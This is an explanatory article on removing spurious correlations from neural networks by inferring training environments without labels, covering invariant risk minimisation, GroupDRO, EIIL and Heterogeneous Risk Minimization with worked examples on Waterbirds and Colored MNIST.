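# Creating training environments without labels to remove spurious correlations from neural networks

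## Spurious correlations, environments and interventions

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but weakens, disappears or reverses elsewhere. Neural networks readily exploit such links. One family of remedies, invariant learning, compares several versions of the data, called environments, in which the spurious link varies but the reliable links do not. It trains the network to depend only on the links that stay the same. Most datasets don't record environments, so researchers have sought ways to create them without labels. An algorithm can split the existing samples into groups or alter samples to make new ones.

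The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 5% against a forest, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

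Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over all n training samples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, this way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but this average weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set, so rare combinations barely affect it. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations, was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

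### Why ordinary training learns the background

The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 awkward ones, so a failure to fit the rare groups cannot be the explanation. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) hypothesises that the network quickly learns a simple pattern that handles most of the samples, then memorises the few that contradict it. This fits the numbers, because memorising the exceptions does not help the network classify new birds.

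There is decent evidence for the first half of that story. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and every few epochs recorded its output for landbirds on land, once for the whole picture, once for the bird alone and once for the background alone. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. They also derived a condition for this in a simplified mathematical model of training. Let α be the fraction of samples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let s and c be the strengths of the spurious and the true feature. The spurious feature gets ahead early in training when

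s(2α − 1) > c.

At Waterbirds' 95%, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.9, so a background signal about 11% stronger than the bird signal is enough. The result also implies that, during this early phase, the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss from giving each class probability 1/2) on samples where the background matches the bird, and above log 2 on the rest. The losses of a partly trained network can therefore help identify the samples that break the correlation, which is useful for inferring environments.

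LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a stronger result for a small nonlinear network. The true label is the exclusive-or of two input bits, so neither bit alone predicts it, while a third bit, the shortcut, agrees with the label most of the time. Stochastic gradient descent learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, after which the true signal stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 1 on samples where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails, even with enough samples to learn the exclusive-or if the shortcut were absent. The full proof requires the share of samples where the shortcut fails to shrink towards zero as the input dimension grows. Their preliminary evidence suggests that with a constant share, the network eventually learns the true rule but does not forget the shortcut.

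### Environments and the invariance condition

An environment is a subset or version of the data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as chest X-rays from one hospital or bird photographs from one country. Pooled data mix samples from several environments without recording which environment each sample came from. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, and spurious if it predicts the label in training but the relation changes between environments. Whether a feature counts as invariant therefore depends on which environments are considered. If all the available environments showed waterbirds on water exactly 95% of the time, the background would count as invariant.

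Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the requirement as a condition on Φ(x), the representation that the network computes from input x:

E[y | Φ(x), e₁] = E[y | Φ(x), e₂]

for every value of Φ(x) and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂. In words, once the representation is known, learning which environment a sample came from should not change the expected label. A representation that maps every input to the same value can pass this test while predicting nothing, so any training method built on the condition must also ask for accuracy.

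The condition is easy to check by hand on Colored MNIST. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) constructs this dataset from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in the following steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0–4, 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label with a fixed probability: 80% in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Red stands for 1 and green for 0.

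The digit's shape therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment, which makes it invariant. Colour is spurious because its agreement with the label changes, from 80% in one training environment to 90% in the other. A network that recognised every digit perfectly and ignored colour would still be right only 75% of the time, because 25% of the labels were flipped and the shape doesn't show which ones.

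ERM favours colour because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. When the two training environments are mixed equally, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. A network that combined both cues optimally would be about 94% confident when they agreed. When they disagreed, it would still follow colour, with about 65% confidence, so shape would affect its confidence but not its answer. At test time, when colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, an ERM network reached 17.1% accuracy.

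In Waterbirds, the bird's body completely determines the label, and the background is merely easier to learn, whereas in Colored MNIST the reliable feature is the weaker predictor. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, varied both conditions in small synthetic datasets and found that the effect of model size differed between them. Larger networks relied less on the spurious feature when the true decision boundary was complicated but attainable. They relied on it more when the classes overlapped, so that no boundary could be perfect, especially when few training samples broke the correlation.

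### Three objectives that use environments

Given environments, there are several ways to train on them. Write Rₑ for the average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it such that w is the best possible classifier in every environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

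Solving this directly would mean running an inner optimisation for each environment at every step. Their practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], evaluating the gradient at w = 1.

Here w is a single number that multiplies the network's output. If rescaling the output would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient in that environment is not zero, and the penalty pushes the network to change its features. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to average accuracy.

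Risk extrapolation works on the losses themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the losses across the m environments to the ordinary objective:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

When β is zero, this is ERM up to the weighting of environments. A very large β forces the losses to be equal, even if that means raising the loss in environments where the network was doing well.

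Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss and takes gradient steps on the weighted samples.

IRM favours a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, risk extrapolation favours equal losses across environments, and GroupDRO favours a low loss in the worst group. Colored MNIST shows how GroupDRO differs from the other two. A rule that predicts from colour with 80% confidence has a cross-entropy loss of 0.50 in the first training environment and 0.36 in the second, while a rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a loss of 0.56 in both. ERM selects colour because its average loss is lower, and GroupDRO selects it because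 its worst loss, 0.50, is also lower. Risk extrapolation penalises the gap between colour's two losses, so with a large enough β it selects shape. IRM also selects shape, because 80% confidence in colour is right for the first environment but too low for the second, and no confidence level suits both unless the classifier ignores colour.

GroupDRO reweights groups, while IRM penalises features whose relationship to the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under regularity conditions, a solution of the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of the environments' losses. So if colour helps predict the label in both training environments, no weighting of the two will teach a network to ignore it. The accuracies Krueger and colleagues report on Colored MNIST support this.

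| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Risk extrapolation (variance penalty) | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Krueger and colleagues mark some of their Colored MNIST results as tuned on the test set, so the table is better evidence of what the objectives can achieve than of what a practitioner would get without test data. Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, now says there is limited evidence that it beats ERM more generally.

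On Waterbirds, by contrast, GroupDRO does very well. Sagawa and colleagues gave it four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and in two of them the background always predicts the wrong label. GroupDRO minimizes the worst-group loss, which is high for a network that relies on the background. It needs groups in which the shortcut fails, whereas IRM and risk extrapolation can work with environments in which the shortcut only varies in strength.

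A large network can drive the training loss to nearly zero in every group, which leaves GroupDRO no worse group to give more weight. GroupDRO therefore needs strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a heavy penalty on the size of the weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for GroupDRO and 21.3% for ERM. After a wider search over settings, it was 91.4% for GroupDRO and 63.7% for ERM. Sampling the four groups equally often gave 88.0%, so most of GroupDRO's gain over ERM on this dataset comes from knowing the groups.

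Risk extrapolation's penalty cannot distinguish an environment that the network underfits from one with noisier labels. When the labels are noisier, it equalizes the losses by making predictions worse in the other environments. IRM handles unequal noise better, but Krueger and colleagues found that risk extrapolation outperformed IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits, classes or colour shades also differed between environments.

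### Interventions and direct causes

The usual reason to expect a relation that held across two training environments to hold in a third comes from the theory of causation. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and each effect has an equation that gives its value from its causes plus some noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value, which deletes the arrows into that variable because it no longer depends on its causes. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution, and so a new environment.

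Arjovsky and colleagues use a graph with three variables, X₁ → Y → X₂, where the task is to predict Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both X₁ and X₂ gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The two coefficients sum to 1, so the one on X₁ is small. As long as the causal graph stays intact, the second regression is far more accurate. When σ² is 10, its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for the first. But if we intervene to set X₂ to one million, the equation for Y does not change, so Y stays the same. The second regression's predictions are then wrong by roughly 900,000, while the first regression is as accurate as before.

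The argument generalises because the equation for Y takes only the direct causes of Y as inputs. An intervention on any other variable leaves this equation unchanged, and an intervention on a direct cause changes only the value of an input. The expected value of Y given its direct causes is therefore the same in every such environment, so using the direct causes as the representation satisfies the invariance condition. This requires that the direct causes be recoverable from the input and that any interventions on Y itself leave that expected value unchanged, though they may alter the amount of noise within limits. As in the regression example, a predictor built on causes loses any accuracy the effects would have added where the old correlation still holds.

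Colored MNIST has the same graph. Shape influences the label and the label influences the colour, so each change in how often colour and label agree, from 80% to 90% to 10%, intervenes on the equation for colour. But the network receives pixels, which mix shape and colour. It has to separate the two before it can ignore colour, and a causal graph over individual pixels would not help it do this.

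### Where the environments come from

All of this assumes that someone has recorded the environments, but often nobody has. Sometimes the people who prepared the data discarded the information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, whose makers took digits from different writers under different conditions and shuffled them so that the training and test sets would look alike. In other cases the labels cost too much to collect, or privacy rules forbid collecting them. Creager and colleagues add that even when metadata is plentiful, it can be unclear which of it should define the environments. A medical image, for example, may come with a device number, a department and a hospital. Dividing chest X-rays by hospital does not help remove a cue such as the patient's position if that cue is equally strong in every hospital.

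People also choose environments badly. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, argue that annotators bring their own biases, that humans may not be able to see the patterns that mislead a network, and that different patterns mislead different networks. In their results on a version of Colored MNIST, GroupDRO with the human-provided environments had a worst-group accuracy of 10.1%, no better than ERM, for the reason worked out above. It reached 69.7% with groups that an algorithm had found by picking out the digits in the less common colour for their class. Lopez-Paz, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Federica Russo, concedes that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

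One way to do without the labels is to change the samples. Cutting a gull out of a lake scene and pasting it onto a forest is close to a literal intervention on the background, because the bird's class stays the same while the background no longer depends on it. Environments generated this way can contain combinations that the original data lack. However, a person or model must identify which part of a sample can change without changing the correct answer, and an edit that damages the bird along with the lake weakens the feature the network should learn.

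The other way is to split the existing samples into environments without editing them. For Waterbirds, a useful split would put birds on matching backgrounds in one environment and birds on mismatched backgrounds in the other, so that the background's relation to the label reverses between the two. This approach is limited to the samples in the dataset, which include only 56 waterbirds on land. The choice of split also matters. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Other splits do harm. If Colored MNIST is divided by whether the digit's shape agrees with the label, shape agrees 100% of the time in one environment and never in the other, so an invariant learner would discard the one feature it should keep. Without further assumptions, pooled data cannot show which split is right. An algorithm that infers environments therefore needs a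 hint, and the most readily available one is the ERM network's tendency to learn the easy feature first.

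## Inferring environments adversarially from a trained model

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts with a network that has already learned the shortcut. The method searches for the split of the training data on which that network is least invariant, then trains a second network to be invariant across the split. If the first network recognises waterbirds by the water, this split separates birds on matching backgrounds from birds on mismatched ones.

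### From a frozen model to two environments

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a reference model Φ̃ on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze its weights.
2. Give each sample i a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1. Its probability of belonging to environment 2 is 1 − qᵢ. The starting values are random.
3. Adjust the qᵢ by gradient ascent to make the frozen model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
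4. Draw an environment for each sample according to its qᵢ.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the two environments, using IRM, GroupDRO or any other objective that needs environments.

The soft assignments are there so that step 3 has a gradient to follow. With N samples in total, and qᵢ(e) standing for qᵢ in environment 1 and 1 − qᵢ in environment 2, the loss of environment e is

R̃ₑ(Φ, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

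and step 3 solves

q* = argmax_q Σₑ ‖∇w R̃ₑ(w·Φ̃, q)‖, evaluating the gradient at w = 1.

Step 3 raises the same gradient penalty that IRMv1 lowers. It does this by changing the environments while the network stays fixed, whereas IRMv1 changes the network and keeps the environments fixed. These opposing goals make the method adversarial, though only for one round. The method adds little computation on large problems. On Waterbirds, training the reference model and adjusting q for 20,000 steps added 0.4% to the training time.

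For a binary task, step 3 can be solved by hand. Suppose the reference model outputs one score s, the log-odds of label 1, which corresponds to a probability p. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of sample i's loss with respect to w is

gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) sᵢ.

Raising w makes every prediction more confident. That lowers the loss on samples the model classifies correctly, so their gᵢ is negative, and raises it on samples the model gets wrong, so their gᵢ is positive. The objective is then

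(1/N) ( |Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ| + |Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ) gᵢ| ).

Positive and negative terms cancel if they share an environment, so the maximum occurs when all the model's successes are in one environment and all its errors are in the other. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes EIIL similarly: one environment contains the samples the model confidently gets right, and the other contains those it gets wrong.

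### Proposition 1 and the binning shortcut

Creager and colleagues justify the search with a result about a binary spurious feature z and a model whose score S(x) depends only on z. They measure how badly a split breaks the invariance condition by the sufficiency gap, the average difference between the two environments in the expected label at a given score:

Δ = E | E[y | S(x), e₁] − E[y | S(x), e₂] |.

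Proposition 1 has two halves. For a model that relies only on z, the split that most violates invariance puts the samples with y = z in one environment and those with y ≠ z in the other. Conversely, if the label agrees with z at different rates in two environments, the model that most violates invariance is one that relies only on z. The proof is short. When z = 1, the expected label is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and when z = 0 it is the other way round. The gap is therefore 1, and no gap between labels of 0 and 1 can be larger. (For the second half, the proof covers only this all-or-nothing split, although the proposition's wording is broader.)

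By the same measure, the two training environments that come with Colored MNIST are weak. The expected label for a red digit is 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other, so the gap for a colour-based model is 0.1. Splitting the examples by whether colour and label agree raises the gap to 1.

The proposition also suggests a shortcut that needs no gradient ascent. Sort the samples into bins by the reference model's output, so that all the samples in a bin look alike to the model. With labels of +1 and −1, the violation is approximately

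Σ_b ( Σ_{i in b} yᵢ qᵢ − Σ_{i in b} yᵢ (1 − qᵢ) )²,

which is largest when each bin sends its positive samples to one environment and its negative samples to the other.

Swapping the two environments within a bin doesn't change that bin's score, so several splits can score equally well. Suppose the model is so confident that all samples fall into two bins, "almost certainly 0" and "almost certainly 1". If the positives from both bins go to environment 1, the environments reproduce the labels, and no representation can satisfy the invariance condition. Swapping the environments in one of the bins instead separates the samples the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions are equally good, and in practice they used the split by errors. The gradient penalty does distinguish the two splits. For a colour classifier on Colored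 MNIST with the correct 85% confidence, the penalty is 0 for the split by label and about 0.44 for the split by errors.

### Colored MNIST worked by hand

In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. The two are independent once the label is known, so the share of each combination is the product of the two individual shares.

| Agrees with the label | Share of images (%) | Environment if the reference model uses colour | Environment if the reference model uses shape |
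|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 63.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour only | 21.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Shape only | 11.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3.75 | 2 | 2 |

If the reference model uses colour, environment 1 holds the 85% of images whose colour agrees with the label, and environment 2 holds the other 15%. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in environment 1 and for none in environment 2. Shape predicts it correctly for 75% of the images in each environment (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so an invariant learner keeps shape.

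An ordinary ERM network is nearly as good a reference as a pure colour classifier. Even a network that makes optimal use of both cues follows colour whenever they conflict, so it misclassifies exactly the images whose colour disagrees with the label. With an ERM reference and IRM in the last step, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM and a ceiling of 75%. The binning shortcut reached 69.0%.

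Shape stayed at 75% in both environments because of two properties of the dataset. To see which, write v for the shape and apply Bayes' rule within an environment e:

odds(y = 1 | v, e) = [ P(v | y = 1, e) / P(v | y = 0, e) ] × odds(y = 1 | e).

Invariance requires the left-hand side to be equal in the two environments.

- **The bracket.** Within an environment, the label determines the colour, so conditioning on the label and the environment is the same as conditioning on the label and the colour. If shape and colour are independent given the label, the bracket is the same in both environments.
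- **The label odds.** Let a₁ and a₀ be the rates at which colour agrees with labels 1 and 0. The split multiplies the original label odds by a₁/a₀ in environment 1 and by (1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀) in environment 2. These factors are equal only if a₁ = a₀.

Waterbirds satisfies the second condition almost exactly. Its training set has 1,057 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on matching backgrounds, and 56 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on mismatched ones, so waterbirds make up 23% of each environment in an ideal split. The first condition is harder to check. If the 56 waterbirds on land were mostly gulls, the birds' appearance would also differ between the environments.

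If colour agrees with one label more often than with the other, shape can look unstable across environments, which could lead an invariant learner to rely less on shape. Suppose that colour agreed with label 1 in 95% of cases and with label 0 in 75%, with equal numbers of each label. A digit whose shape indicates class 1 would then have label 1 with probability 79% in environment 1 and 38% in environment 2.

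Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, call the requirement of equal label odds "label balance". They found that EIIL violates it on MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another, where word overlap is a misleading cue. The ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other. On HANS, a test set designed so that overlap misleads, EIIL with IRM scored 65.4%, barely above ERM's 64.9%. Reweighting the labels to restore balance didn't help by itself (63.9%), so label imbalance wasn't the only problem.

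Their other criterion, "falsity exposure", concerns datasets with several shortcuts. Suppose that colour and a patch in the image both predict the label spuriously, colour more strongly, and that the two are independent given the label. The reference model relies on colour, so the split exposes colour. But the patch looks invariant, by the same calculation that kept shape at 75% in both environments, so the new network can still use it. On a version of Colored MNIST with such a patch, EIIL with IRM scored 50.6%, the same as ERM. Even splitting by the true colour agreement scored 50.7%, so inferring this kind of split more accurately would not have helped.

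As a remedy, Chen and colleagues divide the data into groups within which the reference model's output no longer predicts the label, then reweight the labels in each group. This raised accuracy to 62.5% on the patched digits and 69.1% on HANS.

### When the reference model has learned the right feature

If the reference model uses shape, as in the last column of the table, the 75% of images it classifies correctly form environment 1 and its errors form environment 2. This is the harmful split from the previous section. Colour is right in 63.75/75 = 85% of the first environment and 21.25/25 = 85% of the second, so colour looks invariant and shape does not. An invariant learner therefore discards shape and keeps colour, which is right only 10% of the time at test. The resulting model is worse than the reference model, even though every step worked as designed.

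The amount of label noise determines which case applies. With a noise rate θ, shape agrees with the label 1 − θ of the time, while colour stays at 85%. An ideal ERM network follows whichever cue is more reliable, so it follows colour when θ is above 15% and shape when θ is below. Creager and colleagues varied θ and found the expected reversal, though more gradually than the idealised argument implies:

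- **Above 20% noise**, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the original environments.
- **Between 10% and 20%**, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM.
- **Below 10%**, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

EIIL did well at every noise level when its reference model was a hand-coded colour classifier instead of an ERM model. The failure therefore came from the reference model, not from the later steps.

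They found the same dependence in a regression with the structure X₁ → Y → X₂ from the previous section. Their reference models mixed the causal and spurious features in adjustable proportions, and EIIL recovered the causal relationship only when the reference model relied mostly on the spurious feature.

Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, says that EIIL replaces the assumption that someone has labelled the environments with the assumption that the reference model fails under the shift of interest. Anyone using EIIL therefore needs some reason to think that the easy feature is the wrong one. *ProME* (2026), a newer method that infers environments from the geometry of a network's representations, also starts from the premise that learning without supplied environments requires extra information or an explicit bias.

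### Waterbirds and the undertrained reference model

There is good reason to think that the reference model relies on the background in Waterbirds, but only early in training. Creager and colleagues trained the reference ResNet50 for one pass through the data (one epoch) and found that longer training made the inferred environments less useful. They suspected that the background dominates the network's early predictions.

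A fully trained ResNet50 classifies every training image correctly, so every gᵢ is negative. Because no terms cancel, the objective has the same value for every possible q. It therefore no longer provides a signal for choosing q, even if the network still relies heavily on the background.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, later supplied theory for the one-epoch choice. They proved that in a wide two-layer network, the influence of a spurious feature on the output grows at each early step in proportion to

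(n_same − n_other) ‖v‖²,

where n_same is the number of samples in a class that have the feature, n_other is the number in the other class that have it, and ‖v‖ is the feature's strength. A strong and common shortcut therefore pulls the outputs for matching and mismatched samples apart within the first few steps.

With the one-epoch reference and GroupDRO in the last step, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.9%. GroupDRO needs an environment in which the shortcut fails, and EIIL provided one by putting most of the birds on mismatched backgrounds in the same environment.

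Yang and colleagues report a higher figure for EIIL, 83.5%, but also found that EIIL puts many mismatched birds in the majority group. Their method, SPARE, clusters the network's early outputs separately within each class. GroupDRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's groups, so imperfect sorting lowers EIIL's figure by about four points.

Stopping early does not determine which shortcut the method removes. UrbanCars is a dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts: the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when each shortcut was misleading.

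| EIIL's reference model | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 1 epoch | −4.2 points | −24.7 points | −44.9 points |
| Trained for 2 epochs | −21.5 points | −6.8 points | −49.6 points |

One more epoch swapped one weakness for the other. EIIL still beat ERM on the worst case (50.6% against 28.4%), but SPARE reached 76.9%.

Results on naturally occurring shortcuts are less encouraging. In Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class set of photographs, Yang and colleagues found that networks associate green leaves with insects and mistake some frogs for insects. EIIL lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 69.2%, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned it with group labels made for the purpose. This is only one dataset, but its shortcut arose naturally, so it is closer to the situations where people would want to use the method.

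The objective in the last step also matters. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) keeps EIIL's first stage and varies the second. The scores were 58.5% with IRM, 68.2% with distributionally robust optimisation and 72.6% with a new penalty on the network's internal representation. The last two scores varied by several points between runs, so their order is uncertain.

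### CivilComments

The CivilComments result needs careful interpretation. ERM does poorly at detecting toxicity in comments that mention certain identity groups. Creager and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 269,038 comments. Because gradient ascent over so many assignments is slow, they instead split the data by the reference model's errors and trained the final network with GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, and average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%.

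They chose the reference model by the final network's worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels to compute. The selected model was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same answer, so its errors were all the comments of the other class. The "inferred environments" were therefore the toxic and non-toxic comments, and the procedure amounted to GroupDRO with the class label as the group. As they disclose in an appendix, this is the split by label described above, which carries no information about any shortcut. The 5.4-point gain is real, but it is evidence for balancing the classes and provides little evidence about environment inference.

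### Origins in fairness research

The idea of searching for a worst-case split came from work on fair prediction without demographic data. In the United States, for example, lenders must follow fair-lending rules but generally may not ask applicants for their race, religion or sex. A developer in that position wants a model that works for every group without knowing which group each person belongs to.

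Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, proposed training two models against each other. A learner h predicts the label, and an adversary f looks at each sample's features and label and gives it a value between 0 and 1. The two play the game

min_h max_f Σᵢ λᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where λᵢ = 1 + n f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ).

The adversary raises the weights where the learner's loss is high, and the learner responds by improving there. The constant 1 keeps every sample in the training loss, and dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising the loss by scaling up all the weights.

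The adversary is deliberately simple. An earlier approach gave extra weight to the samples with the highest loss, many of which may just have wrong labels. A linear adversary, which worked best on Lahoti and colleagues' small datasets, can only pick out regions that a simple rule describes, so it can find a poorly served group that shares some characteristics but cannot easily single out scattered errors.

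Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. The lowest AUC for any demographic group rose from 0.867 to 0.881, and the AUC for the smallest group rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the lowest group AUC fell slightly, from 0.674 to 0.658. They attributed this to noisy labels and a weaker link between the protected groups and the other columns.

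Like adversarial reweighting, EIIL searches for the worst case, but it looks for groups whose shares of positive labels differ at the same score, rather than groups with high loss. Group sufficiency, an existing criterion from fairness research, requires these shares to be equal across groups. It is the invariance condition with demographic groups as environments.

To compare the two methods, Creager and colleagues built Adult-Confounded. They resampled census records so that, among both Black and non-Black people, 94% of men and 6% of women had the high-income label in training, then reversed the proportions at test. A model that predicts income from sex alone is right 94% of the time in training and 6% at test. Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for adversarial reweighting and 78.8% for EIIL with IRM. The reversal favors EIIL, since Lahoti and colleagues designed adversarial reweighting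 to help neglected groups, not to handle a correlation that changes sign. All three accuracies are optimistic because each method's settings were chosen using up to 20 evaluations on the test set.

An ablation that removed one component at a time helps show where the gain comes from. Full EIIL scored 79.8% in these runs. IRM with randomly assigned environments scored 17.6%, so the invariance penalty did not help without an informative split. Training on EIIL's environments without the penalty scored 69.2%. IRM averages the loss within each environment before adding the two, which gives each sample in the small environment of errors more weight. On this dataset, that reweighting accounts for most of the improvement over ERM, and the penalty adds about ten points.

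Unlike adversarial reweighting, EIIL fixes its environments before it trains the final network. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the environment assignments and updating the network, but saw no benefit. One difficulty, they note, is that the network would have to stay invariant across every set of environments found during training.

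## Inferring environments and training the predictor together

EIIL infers its environments once, from a frozen reference model, so any error in that model carries through to the final network. Joint methods repeat the inference over several rounds. In each round, they train a predictor on the current split of the data, then use what it has learned to make a better split. If this works, the first split can be rough, because later rounds correct it.

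### The invariance set

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, begin with a definition. The invariance set of a collection of environments E contains every representation Φ(X) for which the environment adds no further information about the label:

I_E = { Φ(X) : H(Y | Φ(X)) = H(Y | Φ(X), E) }.

H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains given the quantities after the bar. A constant representation belongs to this set, so they look for the member that carries the most information about the label, the maximal invariant predictor:

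S = argmax I(Y; Φ) over all Φ in I_E.

Adding an environment can shrink the invariance set but never enlarge it, because a feature must be invariant across every environment to stay in the set. If the environments are too few or too coarse, spurious features remain. One example is a collection of cat and dog photographs, each with a background and a photographer's signature. In one environment, 90% of the cats are in water with Irma's signature and 10% are on grass with Eric's, and the dogs follow the opposite pattern. In the other environment, the signatures are swapped but the backgrounds stay the same. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is spurious, but the background still looks invariant. Splitting each environment into its 90% and 10% parts would show that the background is spurious too.

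However, making that finer split requires knowing that the background is the feature to split on, and finding this out requires environments. Because each problem depends on the other, Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) alternates between inferring environments and finding the features to split on.

### How HRM alternates

HRM assumes that each column of the input is either invariant or spurious. It learns a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every column. The product M ⊙ X, taken column by column, is the current estimate of the invariant features. The remainder, Ψ = (1 − M) ⊙ X, is the variant part.

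The clustering module sorts samples by how the label depends on the variant part. Each of K clusters has a weight qⱼ and its own regression function fⱼ. Write hⱼ(ψ, y) for the normal density of y with mean fⱼ(ψ) and a fixed variance σ². The module minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ)

by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between computing each sample's probability of belonging to each cluster and refitting the regressions with those probabilities as weights. It then assigns each sample to environment j with probability proportional to qⱼhⱼ. Two samples with similar inputs can therefore land in different environments if their labels follow different rules.

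The prediction module takes these environments and minimises the average loss plus two penalties. One is the variance of the loss gradient across environments, which is large when training on different environments would change the predictor's weights in different ways. The other grows with the number of columns the mask keeps. This produces a new mask, whose complement goes back to the clustering module. In the first round there is no mask, so the clustering module uses all the columns.

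Leaving out the invariant features should make the environments easier to separate, because these features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and so make the clusters' regressions look alike. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that two environments' label distributions differ at least as much given only the variant features as given the whole input. They assume that the invariant features add at least as much information about the label when a predictor fitted in one environment is applied to another as they do within either one.

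Their main guarantee, Theorem 4.3, has two halves:

- Given environments with the same invariance set as all possible environments, the prediction module finds the maximal invariant predictor.
- Given the maximal invariant predictor, and pooled data that include every possible environment, some split both minimises the clustering objective and yields the right invariance set.

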